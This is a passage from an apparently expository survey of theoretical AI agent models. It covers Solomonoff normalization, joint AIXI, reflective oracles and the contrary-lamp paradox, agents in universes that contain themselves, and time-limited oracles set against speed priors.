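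Solomonoff normalization repairs the failure by rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. With it, the joint mixture eventually predicts the percepts of any computable deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The repair indicates that the mixture had failed because it left some probability for there being no percept at all, even though it had ruled out the incorrect percept. Suppose the mixture gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.001, while the other 0.399 is missing because some programs have stopped printing. Rescaling raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.998.

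Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, which weakens the result as evidence against joint AIXI.

Neither theorem depends on running time. Running time would matter in a joint version of S_Kt, so the agent's speed would affect which guarantees hold. Suppose the agent chooses actions by tossing coins, or by any other method whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The actions and the copied percepts together then meet the condition in Filan and colleagues' theorem, so the expected number of times the mixture assigns the correct percept a probability below one half grows at most like log n. If the agent instead chooses its actions by computing S_Kt, there may be no fast program that estimates their probabilities,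 in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The agent would then lose this guarantee of good predictions, although its slowness wouldn't reduce its reward.

### Reflective oracles

One response to missing hypotheses is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it includes the predictor. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that have access to the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program prints a 1, given this input, greater than p?"

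Questions like this can produce paradoxes. Meulemans and colleagues describe a program that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints a 1, and if it always answers no, the program always prints a 1, so both answers are wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, and both answers are acceptable. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can give acceptable answers for all programs at once.

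With such an oracle, one can build a predictor that gives every program with access to the oracle a fixed share of weight and is itself one of those programs. When this predictor is used on the contrary lamp, the room's program queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives "on" a probability above one half, then turns the lamp off if the answer is yes and on if it is no. The room's program has a fixed weight, so the predictor learns it. If the program's description takes 500 bits, the predictor will give "on" a probability other than one half at most about 500 times on average, since each time it loses more than one bit relative to the room's program. After that, it always assigns exactly one half, the oracle's answers are random, and the lamp behaves almost like a fair coin. The predictor's probabilities are then correct, although its guesses are still wrong half the time.

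*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses the same property to show that the reflective predictor can learn rules that cover only some of the data. Suppose every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. M can fail to learn this, just as joint AIXI can fail to learn that percepts copy actions. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that copies at even positions and uses the predictor's own forecasts at odd ones. The two agree at every odd position, so the hybrid can gain an advantage only at even ones, and its total advantage is at most the length of its description. If the description takes 50 bits, the predictor gives the copied bit a probability below one half at most 50 times.

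The argument works only because Kusum's weights depend on description length and not on time. The hybrid contains the predictor, so under a speed prior its running time would include the steps needed to compute all the forecasts at odd positions. It could then lose its weight in the same way as the program for the contrary lamp.

Researchers have used reflective oracles for agents too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) builds a class of environments in which agents can reason about each other. In its main result, the agents use Thompson sampling, which means that each agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The paper proves that their strategies come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

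Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle, an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, partly because a procedure can approximate a suitable oracle and eventually settle on the right answers, although it doesn't indicate when it has done so. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adds that not all reflective oracles can be approximated this way. But Wyeth and Hutter consider it a serious limitation that reflective AIXI is still a computationally unbounded model of intelligence. They don't know how it would treat recursive self-improvement, since an agent that already gets its answers immediately has no obvious use for a faster version of itself.

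### Universes that include the agent

In Meulemans and colleagues' framework, each hypothesis is a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. An agent's choice can then be evidence about agents that resemble it. An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it can have good reason to cooperate.

The framework can use a reflective oracle, but Meulemans and colleagues also propose a new one that answers questions about the predictor directly. Each question is whether the predictor, after a given history, gives the next bit a probability greater than p. The predictor is a mixture of universes, and programs in those universes can query the oracle in the same way. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists and that the predictor's forecasts become accurate in every universe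 in the mixture. Unlike a reflective oracle, the new oracle doesn't have to assign a 0 or a 1 to a program that never prints anything.

The universes' weights depend on the length of their descriptions. The new oracle does come with a limit on computing, but it applies only to oracle queries. Before printing each bit, a universe has to fix the maximum number of queries it may make, but it can run for any number of steps. A universe that takes 2^1000 steps per bit has the same weight as one that takes ten, if their descriptions are equally long. The limit on queries is there to make the existence proof work, and it also means that agents can plan only a fixed number of rounds ahead.

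The agent's thinking time doesn't matter here either. Meulemans and colleagues note that explicit reasoning about another agent's actions gives an imperfect predictor more computation but no new information. Such reasoning would be redundant for their ideal agent, since the oracle's answers already account for all of it. They acknowledge that these agents are incomputable, that practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth, and that all the agents have to share one oracle whose answers are consistent from the beginning.

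Dividing each universe's weight by its running time would not make this a speed prior of the usual kind. A universe would take some steps to write down a question, but the answer would arrive at once, however much computing it replaced. Containing the predictor could therefore add almost nothing to a universe's running time, while an ordinary calculation of the same difficulty would add all of its steps.

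### Oracles with a time limit

An undated forum post, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, comes closer to combining self-reference with limited time. Its oracle's answers have to be correct only for programs that finish quickly, and an algorithm can compute them.

Limiting each program's running time isn't enough, because a program can query the oracle about a longer run. Suppose a program runs a long calculation for n steps and, if the calculation hasn't finished, queries the oracle for the output of the same program with a limit of 2^n steps. Writing down 2^n takes only about n binary digits, so the program stays within its own limit. The next program in the chain can do the same. If the first limit is 10 steps, the next is 1,024, the one after that is 2^1024, and the limits keep growing, so the chain can find the result of any calculation that ever finishes. The post therefore requires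 that no query in a chain allow more time than the limit set at the start.

Even with this restriction, the oracle can hide a great deal of computing, because the limit applies to each program separately and not to the total. The post compares a chain of questions to a line of people who each do some work on a sheet of paper and then pass it on. Each program in the chain runs only briefly, but together they can complete any calculation that fits on the sheet, even if it takes exponentially many steps.

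The post suggests that such an oracle could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, but it doesn't construct one. A commenter notes that the proof that these oracles exist isn't rigorous. Such a version would also impose a cut-off on computing time, whereas the speed prior penalizes it gradually. A comment on another post, *World-models containing self-models*, says that reflective oracles lack "an obvious bounded analogue".

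Lewandowski and colleagues object that earlier embedded versions of AIXI ignored the problem of learning with limited capacity, but their own limit isn't on running time either. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply a speed prior to worlds containing the predictor itself. Anyone who attempts this will have to choose between two kinds of predictor. A predictor that stays close to the speed prior on all data must sometimes be very slow, so worlds that depend on its forecasts may have almost no weight. A fast predictor can have substantial weight in its own sum, but its probabilities will be far from the speed prior's on some data.
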